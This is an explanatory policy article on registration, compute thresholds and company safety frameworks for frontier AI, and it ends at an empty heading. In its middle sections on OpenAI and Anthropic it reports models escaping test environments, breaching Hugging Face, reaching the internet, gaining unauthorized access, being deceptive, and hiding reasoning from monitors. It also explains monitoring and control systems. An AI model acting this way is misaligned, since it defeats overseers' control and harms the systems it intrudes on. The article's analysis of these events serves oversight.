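# Registration and precautionary duties for developers of frontier AI

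## What registration and precautionary duties are, and how training compute is counted

Frontier AI models are general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Few companies can afford to train them. Since the early 2020s, governments in the United States, China and Europe have begun to place duties on AI developers. A registration duty requires a company to enter itself or its model in an official record. A precautionary duty requires it to look for dangers in the model and reduce them before they harm anyone. Several laws also require companies to report when something goes wrong. The laws differ in what a company must file, what precautions it must take and which companies they cover. These differences are hard to follow without knowing roughly how a model is made.

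### From the training run to release

A model of this kind consists mainly of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Pre-training largely determines their values. The developer feeds in a vast amount of text and other data, split into tokens (words or parts of words), and a program repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. Pre-training can occupy thousands of chips for months. Later training includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program strengthens the behavior that scored well. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT, which was produced by applying such later training to GPT-3, a model that only continued a text.

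A developer's employees usually test a model, write software with it and use it in research before outsiders see it. The developer then deploys the model by making it available to others, commonly through a website or a paid connection for other companies' software, while keeping the weights on its own machines. Some developers also publish the weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the model. The operator of a closed model can cut off access if a danger is discovered, but no one can recall copies of published weights. Theft and leaks have the same effect as publication, even though the developer did not choose it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) recounts that when Meta announced its LLaMA model in February 2023, it gave the weights only to researchers who applied, but users posted them on several websites within a week.

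A legal duty can attach at any of these points. The earliest practical one is when the pre-training run is planned, because the developer must reserve chips in advance and so knows roughly how large the model will be. The European Commission, in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), treats the start of the large pre-training run as the start of a model's lifecycle and asks developers to estimate the computation before the run begins. McKernon and colleagues preferred a later point, just before public deployment, because by then the developer knows what the model can do. They also argued that registering every experimental model would waste time, since many never leave the laboratory.

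McKernon and colleagues' own comparisons favor registration before deployment. In the United States a company must register a new drug before clinical trials begin, a pesticide before manufacture, and a nuclear facility from the design phase. In each case registration comes before the product or facility can hurt the public, and they concede that an AI model might do so before deployment, through a leak or a loss of control in testing. Anderljung and colleagues add that trials with hired testers and use inside the company blur the line between development and deployment. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a database copy of California's frontier AI statute, excludes from its definition of deployment any access given to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A duty tied to deployment alone would therefore not apply during months when a finished model is already in use, which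 is why the statute also covers internal use and the security of unreleased weights.

### Registration, notification and licensing

Three legal instruments come up often in this field. Suppose a company, Tern Labs, plans to start a large training run in March.

Under a registration rule, Tern files an entry with its name, its address and a responsible contact, perhaps with some facts about the model, and then goes ahead. The authority can fine Tern for operating without an entry or for filing a false one. It can also find Tern, question it and check whether it obeys other laws, but it cannot refuse the entry on the grounds that the model looks dangerous. McKernon and colleagues point out that even ordinary company registration makes lawsuits and enforcement actions possible, because it names an agent who accepts legal papers.

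Under a notification rule, Tern can begin training without filing anything, but it must notify the authority within a set time after a specified event. In the European Union, a developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of a model's training computation passing a threshold, or of learning that it will. The rule doesn't restrict the training itself. The authority learns about one particular model at one particular time and can begin to supervise it.

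Under a licensing system, Tern may not act until an authority has examined and approved its plans, and the authority can refuse, attach conditions or later withdraw its consent. If Tern's chips are ready in March and the examination ends in June, Tern pays for three idle months. Anderljung and colleagues distinguish a licence to deploy, which resembles approval to sell a medicine, from a licence to develop. Development licences are rarer, but the United States, for example, requires a special certificate before anyone may test an experimental aircraft. A development licence for AI could require good protection against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run. Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licensing for activities where evidence suggests large-scale harm is possible and other approaches seem inadequate, and they thought it might be excessive for the systems of 2023.

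A law's wording is a poor guide to whether it requires registration or a licence. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a section of the state's business law, prohibits a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This reads like a licence requirement, but it is registration, because nobody has to approve the model. The company only has to file the statement, which identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and pay its share of the office's costs. Conversely, laboratories "register" under the US Federal Select Agent Program for dangerous pathogens and toxins, but registering also subjects them to handling rules, staff security checks and inspections.

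McKernon and colleagues wanted a model registry without licences or mandatory standards because they thought tests of AI safety were still too immature to enforce with confidence. They denied that their registry was a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but listed licensing systems among the things it could later make possible. Both statements are true, because a registry restricts almost nothing by itself but almost any stricter rule would need one.

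### Precaution and liability

The older legal answer to dangerous products is liability. If Tern's model destroys a hospital's records, the hospital can sue, and if a court holds Tern responsible, Tern has to pay. The prospect of paying also gives Tern a reason to be careful beforehand. Liability has the advantages that it doesn't restrict anything that turns out to be harmless and that it leaves the choice of safeguards to the people who know the model best.

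Liability fails as a deterrent when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Say Tern owns assets worth $2 billion, and its next model has a one in a thousand chance of causing $50 billion of damage. The expected harm is $50 million, but Tern can lose only its $2 billion, so its own expected loss is $2 million. A $10 million safeguard that removes the danger is therefore worth the price to the public but not to Tern. The gap is wider still when the harm is mass death, because no payment can make the victims whole. Causation can also be hard to prove. If a stranger has downloaded the weights and altered the model, the injured party must show that Tern's conduct, and not only the stranger's, caused the harm.

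If the chance is instead one in a hundred thousand, the expected harm is half a million dollars, and a law that forces Tern to spend $10 million on the safeguard wastes nearly all of it. Much of the dispute over precaution in AI is about this probability, which nobody has measured. Anderljung and colleagues, who favour regulation, warn that acting too early could also fix rules in place while the technology is still poorly understood, burden safety research, give established companies an advantage over new ones, and let the industry steer regulators who know too little.

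The burden a precaution imposes should therefore weigh heavily in deciding whether to require it. A duty to test a model for dangerous abilities and record the results costs little compared with a frontier training run, and is worth having even if the probability of harm is low. A power to stop the run needs much stronger evidence to justify it. There are also options between these two, since a precautionary duty does not have to involve prior approval. For example, a regulator can fine a company that skips a required risk assessment, possibly well before any injury occurs.

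A law can also impose precautionary duties without replacing liability. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds its duties to those in other laws and leaves existing legal remedies unchanged. It gives private persons no new right to sue when a developer breaches it. In New York, the hospital would therefore have to rely on whatever claim the ordinary law allows, while the state's attorney general could seek a penalty from a large developer that had failed to report the incident as the act requires.

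### Catastrophic risk and systemic risk

The American state laws aim their precautions at catastrophic risk, and California and New York define it in the same words. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also be of one of three kinds:

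- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might coach a small group through the making of a nerve agent.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or does what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight. An unsupervised AI agent that broke into a power company and shut down the grid would be a case.
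- The model evades the control of its developer or user, for instance by copying its weights to outside servers and running on where nobody can switch it off.

Both states exclude dangers from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form, and New York does not count a fall in the value of a company's shares as property damage. The "single incident" requirement excludes much more. If criminals used a model for 50,000 separate frauds of $30,000 each, the victims would lose $1.5 billion, but the definition would not cover the frauds unless a court treated them as one incident.

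The European Union's AI Act uses the term systemic risk, which covers much more than the American definition. Under the definition that the European Commission reproduces, the risk must be specific to the most capable general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the Union's market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that others build on the model. The definition sets no threshold for deaths or financial damage. If thousands of employers used recruitment software built on one model, and the model marked down applicants with foreign surnames, the harm could be systemic while falling far short of the American definition. The nerve agent example would fall under both definitions. A developer cannot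 avoid the EU definition by citing its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to reduce.

### Counting training compute

A law on frontier models needs a way to identify them before anyone can test what they do. Most of these laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations performed to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and the American state laws set theirs at 10^26, ten times as high.

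For a standard language model a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. About two of these, one multiplication and one addition, produce the model's prediction, and about four more work out how to correct the parameter.

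Suppose Tern's model has 4 × 10^11 parameters (400 billion) and Tern trains it on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens (15 trillion). Then C is 6 × 4 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is well above the European threshold and about a third of the American one. If Tern then spends a further 7 × 10^25 operations on later training, the total is 1.06 × 10^26, and the model becomes a frontier model in California and New York as well.

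Tern could instead calculate its compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, the pre-training run would take roughly 9,400 chips 90 days. This method is useful where the formula fits badly, such as for models that activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Putting the full number of parameters into the formula would overstate their compute.

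California and New York count fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications by the developer toward a model's training compute. Whether to count this later training was once disputed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) advised against it because fine-tuning usually took about 1% of the compute of pre-training, and about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Companies also fine-tuned the same model many times, and the research linking compute to performance concerned pre-training. But they also reported that improvements after pre-training could be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute, which is a fair argument for counting later training. Developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, so the low percentages are no longer enough to justify leaving it out.

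The European Commission gives more detail, and generally counts all computation that contributed to the model's abilities. If Tern has a model write 100 practice examples and keeps the best ten for training, the computation for all 100 counts, unless the data are publicly accessible. Safety testing and failed experiments do not count, nor does training a larger "parent" model whose abilities Tern passes on to a smaller one (distillation). The distillation exemption is generous, because much of a distilled model's ability can come from computation that its total leaves out. The Commission accepts estimates within a margin of 30%. This margin makes no difference for Tern's pre-training figure, because 2.5 × 10^25 is still far above the European threshold. The same margin around 1.06 × 10^26 would run from 0.74 to 1.38 × 10^26, on both sides of the American threshold.

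Training compute is useful to regulators because a developer can estimate it before training, at little cost, and the company that rents out the chips can check it. But compute measures only the size of the training effort. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes a model's capabilities as an imperfect proxy for risk, and training compute as even further removed from risk. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using compute as a first filter to select the models that deserve a closer look, and choosing safeguards based on tests of what each model can do.

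A fixed compute threshold also exempts increasingly capable models as training methods improve. According to McKernon and colleagues, better methods were halving the compute needed for a given level of performance every eight to nine months. At the slower rate, developers could match a model that takes 10^26 operations today with about 6 × 10^24 three years later, which is below both the European and American thresholds.

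## The precautions OpenAI and Anthropic set themselves

Several AI companies wrote rules for their own most dangerous models before any law required them to. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares three of these policies. All three set conditions under which the company would halt development or deployment, but left the company free to revise them later. Some of the promises began to apply in 2026, when OpenAI trained a model, Astra, that crossed the highest danger level in the company's own rules.

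OpenAI made its decisions about Astra under its voluntary Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a separate document for the models that Californian and European law covers.

### How a company framework works

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three abilities: helping with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and doing AI research that speeds up AI development. OpenAI chose them because each could lead to what it calls severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That threshold is much higher than the one in the American state laws, so a disaster that killed 500 people could count as catastrophic in California without meeting OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

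The framework sets two capability thresholds for each ability, High and Critical. In hacking, for example, a model is at the High level if it can carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-protected target by itself. It reaches Critical if, with no human help, it can find flaws unknown to the software's makers in many well-protected, important systems and write working attacks on them (zero-day exploits). It also reaches Critical if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target given only a general goal, such as getting into a particular bank's payment network.

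OpenAI tests a model to decide whether it has reached a threshold. It first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have reached the threshold. Experts may then probe the model at length. Testers use a version that almost never refuses a request and give it the best available tools, because a capable attacker would try to get the same performance from it. Even so, OpenAI treats the result as a lower limit on what the model can do. This is sensible because tests also miss misbehavior that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused its employees' access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that the existing tests had not captured.

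When a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must protect its weights against theft and have defenses against misuse in place before release. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, because a model that can break into well-protected systems could break into OpenAI's own. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards should be, so the framework requires it to "halt further development" if a model reaches Critical before they are specified. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

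A panel of OpenAI employees, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can do so without the group's involvement. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. A committee of the board oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. The framework provides for outside testing only when OpenAI thinks a model warrants it and testers are available.

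### Astra, from first warning to release

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in hacking (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It had come to this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of test results and the opinions of experts. "Cannot rule out" is a cautious trigger because restrictions take effect while the evidence is still incomplete.

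OpenAI then paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements. These included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger encryption of the weights. OpenAI also began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, a program that takes actions by itself.

This was less than the halt in the 2025 framework. OpenAI can fairly answer that the halt applied only until it had specified safeguards for the Critical level, and that the August requirements did so. But OpenAI wrote the requirements, judged them adequate and resumed work under them within a few weeks. Anyone checking whether it had kept its promise would have had no earlier standard to compare the requirements with.

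OpenAI had already begun a broader slowdown. In July, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company responded by stopping research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and then restored them one by one. It had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

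Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, told reporters that researchers would have to wait as long as it took to bring their training runs up to the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Sam Altman, the chief executive, explained the requirements by telling the journalist Alex Heath, whom the AI blogger thezvi quotes, that the unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment," meaning they did not reliably do what their developers intended.

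In the new monitoring system, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the staff on duty, who are expected to pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation being monitored. If the models in a training run needed 10,000 chips to produce their output, the monitors would need about 2,000 more.

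On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large run, which was meant for future versions of Astra. Four days later, *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first model OpenAI had placed there. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, a component of web browsers. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and used two flaws that nobody had previously reported. In trials led by experts, it also built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI was reporting the two unknown flaws to the software's maintainers, so outsiders can check part of this account.

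The evidence that Astra was safe enough to release is harder to check. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick a model into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each of 20 independent attempts had an 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 83% of the time. This is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent and the test set is not a sample of ordinary traffic. But the risk from repeated attempts explains why OpenAI also uses automatic filters and stricter limits for accounts it considers risky.

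OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the behavior seen in July. It gave the model extremely hard hacking tasks and deliberately left the surrounding security systems open to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in 56% of tests and Astra in none. This result is encouraging, but it comes from OpenAI's own simulation, designed around an incident it already understood. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the model, includes alignment tests by two outside bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, and a section on whether the model games its evaluations or only pretends to be aligned. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that Astra could hide its reasoning from internal monitors, which would weaken one of the main safeguards.

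OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. According to Android Central, ordinary users could at first have it review code for security flaws but not write attacks. A small group of testers got the more advanced hacking functions, which OpenAI planned to extend to trusted defenders through its Daybreak program. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. The released version still has the abilities that made the model Critical, so the protection depends on the model's refusals, the filters and the account checks continuing to work, and on nobody stealing the weights.

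### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and the turn to safety cases

OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, soon afterwards, but announced on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and for telling users what it had done. GPT-6.1 Astra was more persistent than earlier models. According to Jain, developers want a model that keeps going when a task gets difficult, but such a model is also more likely to exceed its authorization.

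According to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was also more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes reached for outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

OpenAI held this model back because of how it behaved, not because it reached a capability threshold; the company had already released a model at the Critical level. Altman attributed the decision to the normal course of business, since users would not have liked the model. OpenAI also hoped to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning, so it did not lose the cost of pre-training. A deceptive assistant that exceeds its instructions is both dangerous and a bad product, so it is hard to say how much of the decision was a sacrifice for safety and how much was ordinary quality control.

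A separate halt more clearly set back OpenAI's work. On 20 September, a model in training reached the internet through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's later account. GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of those models. OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that it says can stop its research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order.

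OpenAI says its new monitoring caught the September breach within 15 minutes and a staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* also describes a test in which OpenAI replayed the July incident through the new system. In the replay, the alarm came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Both accounts come from OpenAI, but the September case is better evidence because the replay used an incident that OpenAI had already studied.

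On 29 September OpenAI published training guidelines based on safety cases. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power have long relied on safety cases. With this approach, a developer can proceed only after making a convincing argument that the next step is safe, whereas under a threshold system it can proceed unless tests show that the model has crossed a line.

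The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarizes the guidelines, which rest on alignment training, containment and monitoring. For example, developers should penalize a model that cheats on its training tasks, and block the run if the rate at which it recognizes that it is being tested exceeds a set limit. Automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, since a model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to hide its intentions there. Developers should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it could not yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not pre-training or the use of finished models. Thezvi doubted that they would be enough but thought that full adoption would greatly improve on existing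 practice.

By 18 November OpenAI was requiring a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and from internal use to release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It had also decided to train frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI wrote that the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee "may" be involved in these judgments, which leaves open how often they are.

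### Anthropic's policy and its delays

Anthropic's counterpart to OpenAI's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, describes a process that sends high-risk cases to the company's board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. In earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic explicitly promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

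Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor reported the change that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic based the new policy on published plans for its safety work and reports on the risks of its models.

A serious argument for the change is that if a careful company stops and a careless one continues, the dangerous model still arrives, and the careful company has less influence over what happens next. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar argument when he writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. But if two companies are level and each has promised to pause only if it is well ahead, neither has to pause, however dangerous its models are. Such a promise is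 weakest in a close race, when companies are under the most pressure to skip precautions.

OpenAI has had a similar clause since 2025. If a competitor releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. To do so, it must announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor. These conditions make the clause narrower than Anthropic's exception, although OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

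Anthropic still slowed down several times after it dropped the promise. In July it disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations during tests. On 31 August it announced in a post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted hacking evaluations by outside parties and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In September Amodei committed the company to embedding independent evaluators in its operations, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. In later proposals for legislation, Amodei described such evaluators as having "employee-like access." Evaluators with that access could confirm whether a training run had stopped, which the public cannot do from company announcements.

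On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. Anthropic said it made the decision independently of any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on the technology site TechCrunch. A delay this early is hard to verify because an outsider would need to know when the company originally planned to start.

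### Rules that a company can rewrite

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded to Amodei's announcement by saying, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." The objection is that a company can change its own rules whenever they become inconvenient. The clearest example is Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause. OpenAI's 2025 revision of its framework also removed persuasion from the list of abilities it tracks, because the danger did not fit OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and gave less priority to safety drills. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August 2026, as its models approached or reached the Critical thresholds. Two weeks later, OpenAI declared Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient, without mentioning a new version of the framework.

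Revision can also make a rule stricter. OpenAI's August requirements for monitoring and isolation were much more detailed than the 2025 text, and a company that could not revise its rules would have had to keep standards written before anyone had seen an agent break out of a test. But nobody outside the company has to agree to a change, whether it tightens or loosens the rules. Vague wording, such as a standard that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, also lets a company relax its rules without revising the text. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* approved of the general direction of the 2025 safeguards against misuse but found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice."

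Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, thinks that Anthropic's essays no longer matter much and that the public should judge the company by its actions, including its lobbying. By that measure, both companies' record in 2026 is mixed. Both stopped work that no law required them to stop, but OpenAI did much of this after security breaches. The finding of 7 August, which was the framework's own trigger, paused only the Astra work that did not meet the new requirements.

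OpenAI says it lost ground to competitors by choosing to halt in the autumn, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. It now wants common standards so that more careful companies are not at a disadvantage. It proposes that companies prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. It favors measuring that level with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other tests. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own models' scores as a start, but it calculated them with internal code, and InfoCom notes that outsiders cannot verify them.

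## The proposals for a national register of large models, 2023 and 2024

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed that governments begin by finding out who was training the largest models. Companies that wrote their own safety rules also decided how much to disclose about their models, so officials knew only what developers chose to tell them, and developers could only guess at what their rivals had built. Hadfield, a professor of technology and society, wrote the paper with Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, and O'Reilly, a technology publisher. They thought most of the companies were careful, but considered it undemocratic for executives who answer to shareholders to be the only people with full information.

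### The 2023 proposal

Hadfield and colleagues proposed registering developers of generative models above a threshold of size and capability, set slightly above GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Developers would describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office, for example in the US Department of Commerce. The office would protect trade secrets, and developers would keep the weights and data files.

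A break-in at the office could therefore not lead to the theft of a model. The office would also be unable to test models, so it would have to rely on developers' descriptions. The proposal called for substantial penalties for inadequate or deceptive filings, including, at a minimum, removal from the register.

Registration would carry no other duties at first, since existing laws already prohibited many of the worst uses. The proposal contrasted this with the EU's draft AI Act, which attached further requirements and would have put details of each model in a public database.

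Their strictest rule would make it unlawful for companies, individuals and government bodies to deploy an unregistered model or use its services. For example, if a phone maker built an unregistered model above the threshold into its handsets, the phone maker would be breaking the law too. Its lawyers would therefore ask for proof of registration before signing a contract, and the developer would have to register the model to make the sale. McKernon and colleagues compare this with the duty of banks to verify their customers' identities and with the US system for checking that new employees may legally work.

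Losing customers can cost a developer more than a fine. Suppose a developer has $400 million in annual revenue, all of it from business customers. A fine of 4% of revenue, the rate the EU's data protection law uses for its largest fines, would cost it $16 million. If all its customers had to leave, it would lose $400 million a year.

This kind of enforcement works only on developers that have customers, because a company that keeps a model for its own use has no buyer to ask for proof. Customers would also check only that an entry exists, not that it is true. And if the office removed Tern from the register for a false filing, every business using the model would have to stop. An official might hesitate to hurt so many innocent users, so a register needs smaller penalties as well.

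### The fuller design of 2024

McKernon and colleagues, who included Hadfield and worked with her two earlier co-authors, developed the idea into a detailed design. As an example of where to set the threshold, they proposed that a developer register any model that met one of four conditions:

- Its training took at least 10^26 operations.
- Its training data contained at least 10^14 tokens.
- It uses at least 10^12 parameters at a time while running.
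- Its training took at least 10^23 operations, and it either learned mainly from data in a high-risk field, such as biological sequences or cyberattacks, or had shown that it could make such a field easier to enter.

The two compute figures come from the US reporting order of 2023. The fourth condition covers specialised models that could be dangerous at a thousandth of the general compute threshold.

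Tern's model has 400 billion parameters and a total training compute of 1.06 × 10^26 operations, so it meets only the first condition. If Tern named it Plover, the entry might look like this:

| Field | Tern's entry |
|---|---|
| Developer | Tern Labs, Inc.; company number, address, emergency telephone number |
| Model | Plover family, version 1.0; release planned for 1 October |
| Openness | Closed: users get no access to weights, training data or source code |
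| Size | 400 billion parameters, all active |
| Training compute | 1.06 × 10^26 operations, including later training |
| Training data | 15 trillion tokens of text |
| Architecture | Transformer with attention and feed-forward layers; takes in and produces text; can search an outside document store |
| Hardware | Cluster capacity of 9.3 × 10^18 operations a second; the name of the cloud provider |
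| Security | Encrypted weights; two employees must approve any access |
| Tests | Capability and safety tests, with methods and scores; outside testers got past the model's refusals in two ways |
| Function | Writes text and software on request; also good at finding flaws in software |
| Monitoring | Automatic filter for weapons requests; the number of alerts that triggers a review; when Tern will inform the government |

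Tern would already have most of this in its files. The proposal was limited to information that served a stated purpose, so it left out the sources and copyright status of the training data, which developers keep secret to protect a commercial advantage and to avoid lawsuits. It also left out the location of the chips, because saboteurs could use it.

The proposals would allow an error of 5% in the token count and 10% in the parameter count and training compute. The margin on compute matters for Plover because Tern could report 0.96 × 10^26 operations, which is within 10% of the true figure but below the threshold. A developer this close to the threshold should have to register, or at least show its calculation.

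Tern would file before giving the public access to Plover, then confirm or correct the entry twice a year. McKernon and colleagues thought that quarterly reports, which the US government had just proposed, would be too burdensome and that annual entries would become outdated. For a new version of Plover, Tern would usually report only the name, but it would have to submit a full new entry if the version exceeded the family's previous maximum in size, compute or data by 20%. For compute, that means about 1.27 × 10^26 operations. Two years after the first registration, any new version would have to be registered in a new family.

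A developer might try to put all its models into one family to avoid paperwork. To counter this, the proposal would hold every model in a family to the strictest requirement that applied to any of them. The 20% rule is weaker, because a small amount of additional training can give a model a dangerous new ability. The proposal calls for a full entry in that case too, but acknowledges that reliable tests for such abilities did not yet exist.

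Only approved officials could read the full entry. The public could search for Plover and learn whether Tern had registered it, and Tern could display a certificate or logo. The proposal calls this a "stamp of approval," which is misleading because nobody would have approved the model. Customers might take the logo as evidence of safety, so it should state that the government has not assessed the model.

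Developers that failed to register would pay a percentage of their turnover or a daily fine. Businesses that used unregistered models would also pay fines, scaled to their size and how much they used the models, but the proposal argued that prosecuting individuals made little sense. It called for government employees to run the register so that they would learn about the technology. It warned against outsourcing the work, citing the credit ratings that contributed to the financial crisis of 2008 and Boeing's role in certifying its own aircraft.

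### The case for a licence instead

Under this design, the government could read in Plover's entry that outsiders had defeated its safeguards, but the register would not give the government power to delay the release. Anderljung and colleagues considered licensing, which would provide that power. Hadfield is one of their paper's 24 authors, though the paper notes that not all of them endorse every claim.

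The paper also proposes safety standards that a licence could enforce. If Tern's tests found no severe risk but left considerable uncertainty, Tern could release Plover under close monitoring for perhaps 12 months. If the tests showed some uses were dangerous, Tern might have to verify its customers' identities and restrict fine-tuning. If the risk was severe and no safeguard could reliably contain it, Tern should not release the model and should consider deleting it. Tern could enter Plover in the 2024 register in all of these cases.

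A licence to develop would also cover models that never reach the public. Under the 2024 design, Tern could train a model, use it only to design products for sale, and never have to register, however capable the model was. A development licence could also require Tern to keep a record of safety incidents.

Anderljung and colleagues had serious reservations about their own option, some of which apply especially to prior approval. They described tests for dangerous abilities as "qualitative and bespoke," so two examiners might reach opposite conclusions about Plover. To keep companies from steering the agency, they suggest independent advice, staff rotation and waiting periods before officials can work for the industry. They also suggest subsidies to help smaller developers comply, but none of these measures would make the tests more reliable.

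Hadfield and colleagues saw registration as a foundation for licensing later, if licensing proved necessary. Given the tests available in 2023 and 2024, starting with a register was the better choice, because an error in a register is easier to correct than a wrongly refused license. This argument weakens as tests improve and models become more dangerous.

### A working register of pathogens and toxins

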